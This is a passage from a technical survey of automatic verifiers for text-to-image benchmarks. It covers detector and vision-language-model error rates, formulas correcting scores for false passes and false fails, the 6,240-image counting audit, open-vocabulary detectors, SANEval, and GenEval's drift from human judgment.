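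When Jiang and colleagues removed the tools to measure their contribution, the overall GenEval score fell from 0.94 to 0.93, with drops of one point on colours, two on position and three on attribute binding. A one-point change is within the range that Ghosh and colleagues saw from changing the random seed, although Jiang and colleagues call the tools indispensable. The experiment also tests the tools only indirectly, because a separate scoring model picks the best candidate in each round and the final image. The tools can affect the result only through the feedback and the decision to stop, so they might improve the verdicts considerably and still hardly change the final score.

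Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, object to a different part of RAISE. It revises its list of requirements in every round, partly on the basis of earlier verdicts, so one wrong verdict can change what later images have to satisfy. EPIC turns the prompt into a program once and keeps it fixed. Detectors check presence and counts, boxes, masks and depth estimates serve for spatial relations, and a model that compares image regions with text handles most attributes. Each check returns "satisfied", "uncertain" or "violated". With s_k for the result of check k, the program accepts an image only if

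Π_k 1[s_k = satisfied] = 1

so even one uncertain result blocks it. The image with four apples would fail, and EPIC could respond by editing out an apple. For a wrong spatial relation it usually generates a new image, because the whole layout may have to change. If the same checks keep failing, a vision-language model can overrule some of them, including those on attributes. It can't overrule a count, where the detector has the last word.

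On GenEval 2, EPIC raised the score of a single generated image from 34.16% to 71.46%, while RAISE reached 52.23% with the same generator and the same limit of 32 image generations or edits. EPIC also called its vision-language model less often, 2.53 times per prompt against RAISE's 9.12. The score comes from question answering, so EPIC's own detectors didn't grade its images. This is much stronger evidence for the approach than RAISE's one point, but the two systems also differ in how they revise images and when they stop, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 19-point lead is due to the detectors.

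A verifier can also give partial credit within a single check. *SpatialReward* (2026) uses a detector for objects and counts, and scores depth by how far an object is from its required place in the front-to-back order. The score is exp(−|r − r*|), where r is the estimated rank and r* the required one, so an object one place out gets 0.37. For text, the words must match and lie inside the box of the right object. A poster that should read "shop" gets little credit if the word is on the wall beside it.

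*DecoyCount* (2026) examines whether current vision-language models still need such tools to count. It compares models' results with and without explicit guidance on how to count, and tests whether tools can replace the guidance. A general code interpreter tended to raise accuracy, but the gap between guided and unguided results grew from 19.3 to 21.9 points for GPT-6-sol and from 12.0 to 14.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. The paper warns that the wider gap doesn't show that the interpreter did harm, because the interpreter also made the models reason for longer and the guided condition may have gained more. A tool built on SAM 3, the model that Yue and Vance used for counting, narrowed the gap. The paper attributes this difference to SAM 3 supplying the visual evidence that the models lacked, whereas a code interpreter adds computation without identifying what to count.

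## How do detector errors become errors in the score?

A verifier makes two kinds of mistake, false fails and false passes, and their effect on a benchmark score depends on how many of the images are correct. Let H be the human pass rate, s the share of correct images that the verifier passes, and f the share of wrong images that it passes. As a share of all images, sH are correct and pass, and f(1 − H) are wrong but pass anyway. Together they make up the automatic score A:

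A = sH + f(1 − H)

A perfect verifier has s = 1 and f = 0. Suppose a generator gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and the verifier has s = 0.85 and f = 0.05. It passes 765 of the 900 correct images and 5 of the 100 wrong ones, so the generator scores 77% instead of 90%.

Epidemiologists have long used this relation to correct the results of screening tests, with the names sensitivity for s and specificity for 1 − f. Recent papers apply it to language models that grade text. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in a few lines, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the direction of the error. Subtracting H from both sides gives the score gap:

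A − H = f(1 − H) − (1 − s)H

The first term is the share of all images that are false passes, and the second is the share that are false fails. As a generator improves, it produces fewer wrong images that could pass by mistake and more correct images that could fail by mistake. An imperfect verifier therefore overrates generators whose pass rate H is below f / (f + 1 − s), where the two errors cancel out, and underrates those above it. This threshold is 25% in the example. Above it, the underrating grows as generators improve, which is one possible cause of benchmark drift, the loss of agreement between a fixed verifier and people over time.

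### Working back to the human pass rate

Solving the relation for H gives

H = (A − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (0.77 − 0.05) / 0.80, or 0.90. The formula requires knowing s and f, so people have to judge a sample of images that the verifier has also judged. The two rates must also hold for the images being scored, and s has to be larger than f. If they are equal, the verifier passes correct and wrong images equally often, so the score contains no information about H and the formula divides by zero.

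Trouble starts well before that point, because dividing by s − f magnifies every error in A, s and f. With s = 0.55 and f = 0.45, a one-point error in A becomes a ten-point error in H. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. For n automatically scored images, and a separate human-labelled sample of m₁ correct and m₀ wrong images, the variance of the estimate is approximately

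[A(1 − A)/n + H²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − H)²·f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

Suppose the verifier from the example is used with 2,000 scored images and 200 labelled ones, of which 180 are correct and 20 wrong. The corrected estimate of H is 90%, with a 95% margin of about 6 points either way. But if the 200 labelled images are a random sample from the same generator, the share that people accepted also estimates H, with a margin of only about 4 points, so the corrected estimate is less precise than one that ignores the verifier.

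Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is the better use of human labels. If the verifier is equally accurate on correct and wrong images, its accuracy has to be at least about 85%, and at that accuracy the correction helps only when half the images are correct. With a more accurate verifier, the correction helps over a wider range of proportions. It would be more useful if one set of labels could be used for many generators, but that requires s and f to be the same for all of them.

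### Errors that cancel

The score gap is zero when false passes and false fails are equally common, even if there are many of both. Suppose people accept 800 of 1,000 images. Each verifier in this table gives a score of 80%.

| s | f | False fails | False passes | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 40 | 40 | 92% | 0.75 |
| 0.875 | 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 80% | 0.38 |
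| 0.80 | 0.80 | 160 | 160 | 68% | 0 |

The verifier in the last row gets 320 verdicts wrong but still produces the correct score. Passing 80% of the images at random could give the same result.

The cancellation also depends on H. For a generator that gets half its images right, the verifier in the second row gives 57.5%, which is 7.5 points too high. If someone adjusts a confidence threshold until the automatic score matches the human one, they may only have found the point where the errors cancel for that generator. Choosing the threshold by kappa, as Ghosh and colleagues did for counting in GenEval, avoids this problem.

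### How misses add up

Most checks require the detector to find every object. If it finds each one with probability r, and its misses are independent, it finds all n objects with probability rⁿ. A detector that finds 98% of objects therefore finds all of them only 92% of the time when there are 4, and 82% of the time when there are 10.

Misses can also cause false passes. If the prompt asks for n apples and the image has n + 1, the image passes when the detector misses exactly one, which happens with probability (n + 1)(1 − r)rⁿ. The table uses r = 0.98 and assumes that the detector never adds a box.

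| Number requested | Correct image passes | Image with one extra object passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 6% |
| 4 | 92% | 9% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 20 | 67% | 28% |

Larger requests therefore lower s and raise f at the same time, even though the detector is equally good at finding each object.

In practice, misses are rarely independent. If they all fell in one image out of fifty, such as an odd drawing in which the detector recognised nothing, the detector would find every object in the other 98% of images, however many objects each contained. Such clustering makes compounding less severe. Crowding lowers r itself, which makes compounding worse.

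*ABACUS* (Lassoued, Loesch and Audigier, 2026) measured how scene difficulty affects automatic counts of objects in edited photographs. An image editor carried out instructions such as "add three boats", and the paper compared automatic counts with human counts on 600 results. Grounding DINO, used alone, matched the human count in 37% of easy scenes, 26% of medium ones and 23% of hard ones. The paper's own method matched it in 89%, 82% and 76%. This method uses SAM 3 to outline the objects, matches them with those in the original photograph, and normally has two detectors confirm each new one. Using one detector instead of two lowered agreement by about ten percentage points.

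Grounding DINO might have done better with another threshold. It was far more accurate on the clean composites that Yue and Vance made, so the images matter at least as much as the choice of detector. But the choice of detector also shifted Wadhwa and colleagues' NumBench scores.

### Comparing two generators

If s and f are the same for two generators, the difference between their scores is

A₁ − A₂ = (s − f)(H₁ − H₂)

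Verifier errors shrink the better generator's lead but keep the order the same as long as s is larger than f. If s or f differs between the generators, the order can change.

| | Generator | H | s | f | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates | First | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| | Second | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Different rates | First | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| | Second | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.695 |

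Detector errors can shrink a 20-point lead between two generators to 16 points, even when the detector's error rates are the same for both. If the rates differ, the better generator can come second. Scoring more images would not help, because the bias comes from the error rates and does not average out.

Both s and f probably differ between generators. GenEval's known weaknesses, such as merging boxes and handling simple drawings poorly, would lower s for a generator that tends to produce crowded scenes or cartoons. f depends on how a generator goes wrong. With r = 0.98 and a request for four objects, an image with one extra object passes 9% of the time, but an image with two extra passes only about 0.6% of the time, so f is higher for a generator whose mistakes are small. In a second test by Lassoued and colleagues, seven editors worked on the same 200 photographs, and Grounding DINO's agreement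 with human counts ranged from 25% for the best editor to 16% for the worst.

If errors have reversed the order of two scores, correcting both with the same s and f can't restore it. The formula subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number, which preserves their order and widens the false lead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case in which a language model graded answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

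The judge was very poor, with s − f at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. When Fiedler measured the rates separately for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. A different method, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is weak, identified the right winner but put its lead at about 15 points. A reasonably good detector would cause smaller errors. But the shared correction also failed on mathematics questions, where the judge was better and the models were almost tied. It put Gemma 8.9 points behind when Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead.

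### An audit of 6,240 generated images

Li and colleagues carried out the most detailed test of these effects for generated images. They produced 6,240 images, half with Qwen-Image-2512 and half with FLUX.2-dev, and had people check all of them. The prompts asked for a specific number of whole objects or of parts on one object.

| | What people counted | Numbers requested |
|---|---|---|
| Whole objects | cell phones, chairs, traffic lights | 2 to 4 |
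| Parts | clover leaflets, turbine blades | 3 and 4 |
| Parts | dresser drawer fronts, power-strip sockets | 4 to 6 |

With three prompt templates per object, this gives 57 combinations of object, number and template. The main comparison of verifiers used the first 20 images of each combination from each generator, or 2,280 in total.

An image passed the human check only if it was countable and showed the requested number of objects. A blurred or malformed object could make it uncountable. Each traffic light also had to be one pole with one signal head, so an image with several heads on one pole failed even if every light was easy to see. FLUX.2's images broke this rule very often, and only 16% of its traffic-light images counted as valid, compared with 88% of Qwen-Image's.

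The three annotators were all authors on the paper. The first labelled every image. The second relabelled a sample of 280 images from the test set and all 360 of its traffic-light images, a total of 600 because 40 were in both groups. The two annotators agreed on whether an image passed for 94.6% of the sample (kappa 0.84) and 86.4% of the traffic-light images. The third annotator labelled the same 600 images and could see the requested number, but not the earlier labels or the generator's name. The third annotator's kappa for whether an image was countable was 0.80 with the first and 0.88 with the second.

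The annotators therefore applied their rules fairly consistently. Using the consensus of all three, where available, raised the average kappa of the vision-language models in the audit only from 0.54 to 0.56, so inconsistent labels explain little of the verifiers' disagreement with people. However, outsiders might not have applied the same rules. For example, someone who asked for three traffic lights might well accept three poles with two heads each.

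### The four detector results

All four tests used YOLO11s, a small, recent detector from the same family as YOLOv3, which Semantic Object Accuracy uses. Two tests used a version trained only on COCO. For the other two, the researchers trained it on labelled images from the audit.

| Detector | Images | Right count on valid images | Score gap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, threshold 0.25 | 1,561 whole-object | 85.5% | −13.58 | 0.294 |
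| COCO, best threshold for each object | the same 1,561 | 95.6% | −3.14 | 0.519 |
| Trained on whole objects | 1,080 whole-object | 87.2% | +4.63 | 0.016 |
| Trained on parts | 1,143 parts | 94.8% | −0.79 | 0.862 |

The first two rows cover only Qwen-Image, and people accepted 96% of those images. Such a one-sided sample tends to lower kappa, as it did for GenEval's single-object prompts.

The published rates are precise enough to recover the number of errors. At the fixed threshold, the detector failed 217 of 1,499 correct images and passed 5 of 62 wrong ones, so s = 0.86 and f = 0.08. If half the images had been wrong, these rates would have given a kappa of 0.77. With the best thresholds, the detector failed only 64 correct images but passed 15 wrong ones, which raised s to 0.96 and f to 0.24. Kappa in the half-wrong sample would then have fallen slightly, to 0.72. The actual increase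 in kappa from 0.294 to 0.519 therefore depends on the sample having few wrong images, although 62 are too few to measure f well. The researchers also chose the best thresholds on the same images they tested on, so they describe the result as a diagnostic.

The third row has a small score gap and almost no agreement beyond chance. The recovered errors for each object explain how that happened:

| | Correct images | Of these, failed | Wrong images | Of these, passed |
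|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell phones | 342 | 69 | 18 | 6 |
| Chairs | 359 | 39 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic lights | 192 | 3 | 168 | 155 |
| Total | 893 | 111 | 187 | 161 |

The detector passed 88% of the correct images and 86% of the wrong ones. Its score was 17.5 points too low on phones, 10.8 points too low on chairs, and 42.2 points too high on traffic lights. These errors largely cancelled out in the total.

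Still, the detector counted traffic lights correctly in 98% of valid images. It passed the invalid images because the rule about signal heads can't be expressed as a count, so an image can have the right number of boxes and still break the rule. Much of the 0.016 thus comes from a condition the detector couldn't check. The failures on phones and chairs are ordinary detector errors.

The parts detector did well largely because the task suited it. Nearly all the images of parts were countable, so most wrong images had the wrong number of parts, which a count can detect. Parts such as drawer fronts and sockets are also regular and easy to box. Across all 1,200 test images, the detector rejected 35 of the 915 correct ones and passed 26 of the 285 wrong ones, which gives s = 0.96 and f = 0.09. The table leaves out 57 images that were also in the training or validation data, but the results are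 almost identical with and without them.

The two trained detectors also differed in how well they preserved the gap between generators. On parts, Qwen-Image led FLUX.2 by 27.2 points when people judged the images and by 26.0 points when the detector did. On whole objects, its lead shrank from 23.5 points with human judges to 9.8 with the detector, mainly because the detector passed so many of FLUX.2's traffic lights.

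### Vision-language models in the same audit

A vision-language model can apply a rule about signal heads if the instructions explain it. Li and colleagues tested five open models, three from the Qwen3.5 family and two from Google's Gemma family. They asked each model for either a count alone or a count with the option of rejecting the image, both with and without a few labelled examples first. Each of the 20 resulting configurations judged all 2,280 images.

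The largest Qwen model, with examples and the option to reject, had the highest kappa, at 0.764, and a score gap of −1.05 points. With the same instructions, Gemma 4 had a gap of only −2.85 points but a kappa of 0.277. Without the option to reject, the Qwen model's kappa was 0.656. But the option also made it reject some valid images, and the share of them that it counted correctly fell from 96.5% to 93.2%.

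The placement of example images also affected kappa. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, the software put the example images before the text, away from their labels, and adding examples lowered kappa from 0.69 to 0.33. When each image was next to its label, adding examples made little difference.

Errors compounded, as described earlier, when the researchers asked several yes/no questions about each image. They asked the largest Qwen model about five questions per image: whether it contained exactly three objects, exactly four, and so on. The model answered 97.1% of the questions correctly, but accepted the right number and no other for only 90.4% of images. If the errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 86%, so they clustered somewhat in the same images.

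All 20 configurations gave a smaller difference between the two generators than people did. People passed 92.0% of Qwen-Image's images and 66.6% of FLUX.2's, a difference of 25.44 points. The configurations gave differences of 0.44 to 17.89 points, and the one with the highest kappa gave 16.32. Its overall rates were about s = 0.94 and f = 0.17, which would have reduced the difference to about 20 points if they had applied equally to both generators. The rest of the reduction comes from rates that differed between the generators.

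The order itself changed when the researchers added a third generator, Z-Image. They used the smallest Qwen model as the verifier, with four sets of instructions, and all four put FLUX.2 ahead of Z-Image although people preferred Z-Image. These are the results for counting without examples or the option to reject, with s and f calculated from the published figures:

| Generator | Human pass rate | s | f | Automatic score |
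|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | 71.3% | 0.95 | 0.18 | 72.7% |
| FLUX.2 | 66.6% | 0.95 | 0.42 | 77.1% |

The verifier was equally good at recognising correct images from both generators, but it passed wrong images from FLUX.2 more than twice as often.

The reversal shows that a verifier can rank generators in the wrong order on a real benchmark, but it is weak evidence about which generator counts better in general. Z-Image leads by 4.74 points in the human labels, with a 95% interval from 1.93 to 7.54, so it is probably better on these prompts. If the 57 combinations are treated as a sample of possible counting tasks, the interval runs from −4.39 to 14.12, and either generator could be better. Without the traffic lights, people and the verifier both put FLUX.2 ahead of Z-Image. Also, only the first annotator labelled Z-Image's images.

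The researchers also tried two stronger commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on clover leaflets and traffic lights, two of the hardest objects. Both models saw examples and could reject images.

| | Human pass rate | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clover leaflets (240 images) | 79.6% | 52.9% | 55.8% |
| Traffic lights (360 images) | 53.3% | 63.9% | 48.3% |
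| Both | 63.8% | 59.5% | 51.3% |
| Kappa on both | | 0.522 | 0.432 |

GPT-5.5's overall gap of −4.3 points combines a gap of −26.7 on clover with one of +10.6 on traffic lights. On valid clover images, GPT-5.5 gave the right number of leaflets only 59.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 only 57.0%, and both tended to count too many. Both companies have since released newer models, so these figures mostly show that a generally capable model could still miscount small parts.

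Vision-language models did much better on simple spatial relations than on counting. On 390 images generated from GenEval's position prompts, the three Qwen models agreed with the first annotator 95% to 96% of the time, with kappas from 0.87 to 0.91. The Gemma models' agreement ranged from 74% to 91%, depending on the model and how the question was asked. A verifier's error rates on counting are therefore a poor predictor of its error rates on position.

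### What the researchers ask benchmarks to report

Li and colleagues argue that a score is a property of the whole combination of generator, prompts, verifier, instructions and scoring rule. They want every automatic score to come with a "verifier selection card", which describes the verifier and gives its reliability on a human-checked sample. For a detector, the description should include the version, the training data, how the threshold was chosen, and the settings for removing duplicate boxes. If the detector was trained on images from a generator, the card should give separate results for images from that generator and from others, because the detector may have learned that generator's quirks.

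The reliability figures should include the score gap, kappa, the accuracy of counts on valid images, and how well the verifier rejects invalid ones. The card should also give the average signed counting error for each object, since overcounts and undercounts can cancel in a total.

For each pair of generators that the benchmark is supposed to compare, the researchers also ask for the comparison distortion:

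D = (A₁ − A₂) − (H₁ − H₂)

D is the difference between the two score gaps, so it is zero when the verifier preserves the human lead exactly. Benchmark designers should decide in advance how much distortion they can tolerate. If the interval for D extends beyond that limit, they should report the comparison as unresolved. This standard is hard to meet. Even with 1,140 human-labelled images per generator, the 95% intervals for D in the audit's main comparison extended about two to three points either way, more than many of the leads between generators on a leaderboard.

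## Can a detector check objects it was not trained on?

The last layer of a closed-vocabulary detector has one set of learned weights per class, and the score for "bird" measures how well part of the image fits the weights for birds. A detector trained on COCO has 80 of these sets, including one for birds and one for people but none for albatrosses or fingers. If the prompt is for an albatross, the best label the detector can return is "bird". A rule that requires the label "albatross" would fail every image, even one that shows an albatross accurately.

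Ghosh and colleagues avoided such failures by taking GenEval's objects from COCO's list, but GenEval therefore tests generators only on objects the detector was trained to find. Most of these are everyday things that are probably common in generators' training images, so a high score is weak evidence that a generator can draw less common things, such as albatrosses. A longer list would still leave some objects out. Ghosh and colleagues hoped that open-vocabulary detectors would remove this limit.

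### Matching words to parts of an image

An open-vocabulary detector computes the weights for a class from its name. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *YOLOE*, describe a simple version. Their detector computes a vector for each of many positions in the image and, with a text encoder, a vector for each search phrase. It then multiplies the two sets:

scores = O · Pᵀ

O has one row per position and P has one row per phrase, so the result contains a score for every pair of position and phrase. Searching for albatrosses only requires adding a row to P, with no new training. The text vectors don't depend on the image, so YOLOE can compute them in advance, which helps make it fast.

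Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding DINO*, let the text influence the search much earlier. Their detector, which VPEval also uses, works in five steps:

1. Convert the image into more than 10,000 vectors, and the text into one vector per token (a word or part of a word).
2. Pass information between the two sets, so that each image vector also reflects the text.
3. Compare every image vector with every token, and keep the 900 image vectors with the best single match.
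4. Refine these 900 candidates into boxes.
5. Multiply each candidate's vector by each token's vector to get the scores, and take the label from the words that match.

The table shows how well the two detectors did on LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 classes that neither used for training. Average precision (AP) summarises how many of the objects a detector finds and how few wrong boxes it adds, across all confidence thresholds. The best possible AP is 100.

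| AP on LVIS | Rare classes | Common classes | Frequent classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (small version) | 18.1 | 23.3 | 32.7 | 27.4 |
| YOLOE (large version) | 33.2 | 34.8 | 37.3 | 35.9 |

These results are weaker evidence about new objects than they seem. Researchers call such tests "zero-shot", but Liu and colleagues use the term to mean only that the detector didn't train on the training images of the dataset it is tested on. They did train it on other datasets, including Objects365, which covers nearly all of COCO's classes. The captioned images they added could likewise have included an albatross.

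A detector may accept any phrase without using every word in it. RefCOCO tests whether a detector can find the one object in a photograph that a phrase describes. The small version of Grounding DINO chose the right object for about 50% of the phrases in one part of the test, and for 89% after training on data of this kind.

### Why the wording changes the score

Rewording a query changes its text vector, so the same part of an image gets a different score. In a photograph from *LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026), the detector OWL-ViT draws the same box around a person for two queries, but scores it 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". At a confidence threshold of 0.1, which VISOR uses with OWL-ViT, the box counts as a detection for "person" but not for "human".

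One study tested four detectors with different wordings of the same class name, such as synonyms, plurals and "a photo of a bicycle". It measured the difference in average precision (AP) between the best and worst wording for each class, and averaged this difference over 30 classes.

| Detector | Gap on COCO | Gap on LVIS |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 23.4 | 29.9 |
| OWL-ViT | 19.8 | 12.2 |
| YOLO-World-v2 | 6.6 | 13.0 |
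| OWLv2 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

The gap between the best and worst of several wordings is larger than the gap between two typical ones, but even with two wordings chosen at random for each class, Grounding DINO's average gap was 9.5 points on COCO and 16.8 on LVIS. No wording suits every detector. On LVIS, putting "a photo of a" before the name lowered Grounding DINO's AP from 62.3 to 35.5 but raised OWL-ViT's from 39.5 to 43.9. OWLv2 looks like the safest choice of the four detectors, although the tests used real photographs. *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses OWLv2 to label objects in generated images.

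AP can hide part of the problem because it depends only on the order of the detections. If a wording halved every confidence, AP would stay the same, but a verifier with a fixed threshold would lose many of its boxes. Soon and Hsieh (2026) measured the confidences directly in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*. For the same large objects, Grounding DINO's average confidence was 0.403 when the query named the class, as in "a dog", and 0.194 when the query was "an object". With the wording fixed, the average was 0.520 for large objects and 0.180 for small ones.

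Soon and Hsieh attribute both effects to the way CLIP learns from whole images. This explanation is doubtful for Grounding DINO, the only detector on which they tested the effect of wording, because it uses BERT rather than CLIP as its text encoder. The measured drop doesn't depend on the explanation.

### Following an albatross through SANEval

*SANEval* tries to get around both missing labels and unlucky wordings by searching for several terms at once. Its benchmark has about 5,250 prompts on counts, positions, colours, shapes and textures. For "three albatrosses", the pipeline would work like this:

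1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash by default, extracts the objects and their numbers from the prompt: albatross, 3.
2. The language model expands "albatross" into "albatross", "seabird" and "large bird".
3. YOLOE searches the image for all of these terms.
4. The language model maps the labels that come back to the objects in the prompt. In the paper's example, it maps "bird" to "albatross".
5. The verifier counts the boxes and compares the total with three.

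For positions, the last step compares box centres instead. For attributes, the pipeline crops each object and sends the crop to a vision-language model with an open question, such as "What color is the albatross?", so that the question doesn't contain the expected answer. A language model then grades the reply from 0 to 1.

Now suppose the generator draws three gulls. YOLOE labels them "seabird", the language model maps the label to "albatross", and the image gets full marks. The paper acknowledges that mapping a broad label doesn't establish the exact kind of object. A COCO detector with a rule that any bird counts as an albatross would have given this image the same result. The instructions for grouping synonyms also include an example that puts "boy", "child", "person" and "girl" under "person", and a verifier that did this couldn't tell a boy from a girl.

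The mapping can also lose real objects. Its instructions allow only one detected label for each object in the prompt, to keep similar things such as stools and benches apart. If an image correctly shows three albatrosses but YOLOE labels two "albatross" and the third "seabird", the mapping has to discard one of the labels, and fewer than three albatrosses are counted. In one of the paper's examples, the model maps "kitten" to the expected cat and discards the label "cat".

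Each extra wording for an object gives the detector another chance to report it when it isn't there. Thakur and Singhal used OWL-ViT to search 100 photographs for objects that were absent according to the annotations. It returned a box above the threshold for 3.6% of queries. But for 6.3% of the combinations of photograph and object, some wordings produced a box and others didn't, so a verifier that accepted a box from any wording would have been wrong at least that often. YOLOE's rates may be different.

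To score counts, SANEval gives each kind of object 1 point if the number is right, 0.5 if the object is present in the wrong number, and 0 if it is missing, then averages these points. Huang and colleagues use the same rule in T2I-CompBench++. The size of the error doesn't affect the score, so an image with five suitcases and one person gets 0.5 for "three suitcases and two people", as would an image with fifty suitcases and nine people.

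This makes the average hard to interpret. The best counting score among the six generators in the paper was 0.61. That could mean the generator produced the right number of objects anywhere from 22% of the time, if no object was ever missing, to 61% of the time, if every object was either missing or present in the right number.

### Correct boxes and missed objects

Four experts checked 24,012 of the boxes SANEval returned and found 96.58% of them correct. This figure is the pipeline's precision, the share of returned boxes that are correct. It does not measure recall, the share of objects in the images that the pipeline finds. If an image contains ten albatrosses and the pipeline returns only one box, which is correct, precision is 100% and recall is 10%. The paper says measuring missed objects would require a separate audit.

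Other results in the paper suggest that the detector often misses objects. The six generators scored between 0.78 and 0.94 on positions in the human evaluation but only 0.34 to 0.46 in SANEval. The two scales may not be directly comparable, but wrong boxes are too rare to explain much of a gap this large. Missed objects and the position rule are more likely causes.

The researchers also ran YOLOE with only the names in the prompt, leaving out the synonym expansion and mapping.

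| | With synonyms | Without | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 0.584 | 0.331 | 43% |
| Positions | 0.403 | 0.098 | 76% |
| Attributes | 0.449 | 0.193 | 57% |

Missed objects would produce roughly this pattern. If leaving out the synonyms halves the chance of finding each object, and misses are independent, scores would fall by about half on checks that need one object and by three quarters on position checks, which need two. The steps clearly have a large effect on the score, but this doesn't show that they make it more accurate, since accepting gulls as albatrosses also raises the score. Comparing both versions with human ratings would have been a better test.

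### What the low correlations could mean

The researchers compared the automatic scores for 500 images with the average of four people's ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two sets of numbers rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

| | Average rating rounded | Average rating unrounded |
|---|---|---|
| SANEval | 0.222 | 0.104 |
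| T2I-CompBench++ | −0.016 | −0.005 |
| GenEval | −0.030 | −0.027 |

With 500 images, the margin of error is about 0.09 either way, so a correlation of 0.104 is barely distinguishable from zero. It is also the more trustworthy of SANEval's two figures. Rounding an average moves it by at most half a point, which would normally weaken a correlation slightly. Rounding could double the correlation only if the changes it made were themselves correlated with SANEval's scores, and there is no obvious reason why they would be.

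The four people saw clear differences between the images that the automatic scores mostly did not reflect. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.848 (a measure similar to Fleiss' kappa, but suited to ordered ratings), so unreliable ratings are not a good explanation for the low figures. The images are also unlikely to have been too similar in quality. Alpha compares the disagreements about each image with the differences between images, so it would have been low if nearly all the images had deserved the same rating.

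To make the comparison fair, the researchers left out objects that the older benchmarks don't support. Missing labels therefore can't explain why GenEval and T2I-CompBench++ did so badly, but the study also provides no evidence about objects such as albatrosses, for which SANEval needs an open vocabulary.

GenEval's result is far from its 83% agreement with annotators in 2023. This may be partly because newer generators make fewer obvious mistakes. Mun and colleagues had GPT-5.5 recheck 227 of their images that GenEval had failed, and it accepted 190. If most rejections are mistakes, a rejection is weak evidence of whether people would like the image. GenEval also has no rule for shapes or textures, which made up two fifths of the sample.

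Neither reason explains the results on counting, where the correlations with people's judgements were −0.22 for GenEval and −0.25 for T2I-CompBench++. Random detector errors would push a correlation towards zero but not below it. The position scores from SANEval and T2I-CompBench++ were also negatively correlated with each other, between −0.20 and −0.24 for all six generators, even though both methods compare the centres of boxes. The calculations may well contain an error.

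Another part of the paper does seem to contain an error. To test how much the results depend on the language model, the researchers replaced Gemini with Llama 4 Maverick. On the roughly 5,000 simpler prompts, this lowered GPT Image 1's position score from 0.437 to 0.332, although the images and the detector were the same. The paper reports the same changes for the 250 harder, human-written prompts, matching to three decimal places for every generator and category, which is almost certainly a copying mistake.

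SANEval does better at ranking generators than at judging single images. Its ranking matched the human ranking on 12 of the 14 pairs of generators that the human evaluation could separate. Both exceptions involve Seedream 3.0, which SANEval ranked second and people ranked near the bottom, level with Imagen 3.0. Six generators are too few to establish how reliable the ranking is. The researchers published the images and the code but not the human ratings, so others can recalculate the scores but not the correlations.

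## Why did GenEval drift from human judgment, and did its replacement help?

GenEval's prompts, detector and thresholds have stayed the same since 2023, while image generators have changed a great deal. Kamath and colleagues argue that as generators change, a fixed automatic judge gradually agrees less with people, which they call benchmark drift. To test GenEval for drift, they had people judge images from eight generators released from 2022 to 2025. Each generator produced one image for each of the 553 prompts, and six also produced a second set from longer versions of the prompts. Three annotators judged every image, for a total of 23,226 annotations, and the majority judgment became the human verdict for that image.

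The annotators answered two yes/no questions, one about whether the image matched the prompt and one about whether the objects were well formed. Only the first counted. The second was there to stop people from rejecting a correct image because it was ugly. These are the results for the original prompts:

| Generator | GenEval | People | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | +2.4 |
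| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% | −3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | −5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% | −7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | −10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | −8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | −11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | −17.7 |

For the last four generators, GenEval's scores were 11.9 points too low on average. (The paper's main text gives 11.0, which doesn't match its table.) Kamath and colleagues point out that papers usually report gains of two or three points on GenEval. People also ranked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image first, while it came third on GenEval.

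These percentages are out of 553 images, so people accepted 515 of Gemini's images and GenEval accepted 417. Even if people accepted all 417 of those, GenEval rejected 98 images that people accepted, or 19% of them. If GenEval also accepted some of the 38 images that people rejected, that share is higher, up to 26%.

### The proposed cause

Kamath and colleagues blame the detector's training data. In COCO's photographs, a dining table usually appears from above, with chairs or people around it. For a dining table prompt, GenEval's detector recognised Stable Diffusion 2.1's table with a confidence of 0.91. But it labelled the table from Bagel, a 2025 model, as a bench, and GenEval reported no dining table.

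The other example is the prompt "a toothbrush above a bus". Bagel correctly put a toothbrush in the sky above a bus, but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. Toothbrushes in COCO tend to be in bathrooms or in people's hands, whereas birds are often in the sky.

The two examples illustrate different problems. The dining table example suggests that newer images look less like COCO photographs. The toothbrush would probably have confused the detector in 2023 as well, but that hardly mattered then because generators rarely managed to draw such a scene. Generators have since started to succeed on prompts where the detector was always weak.

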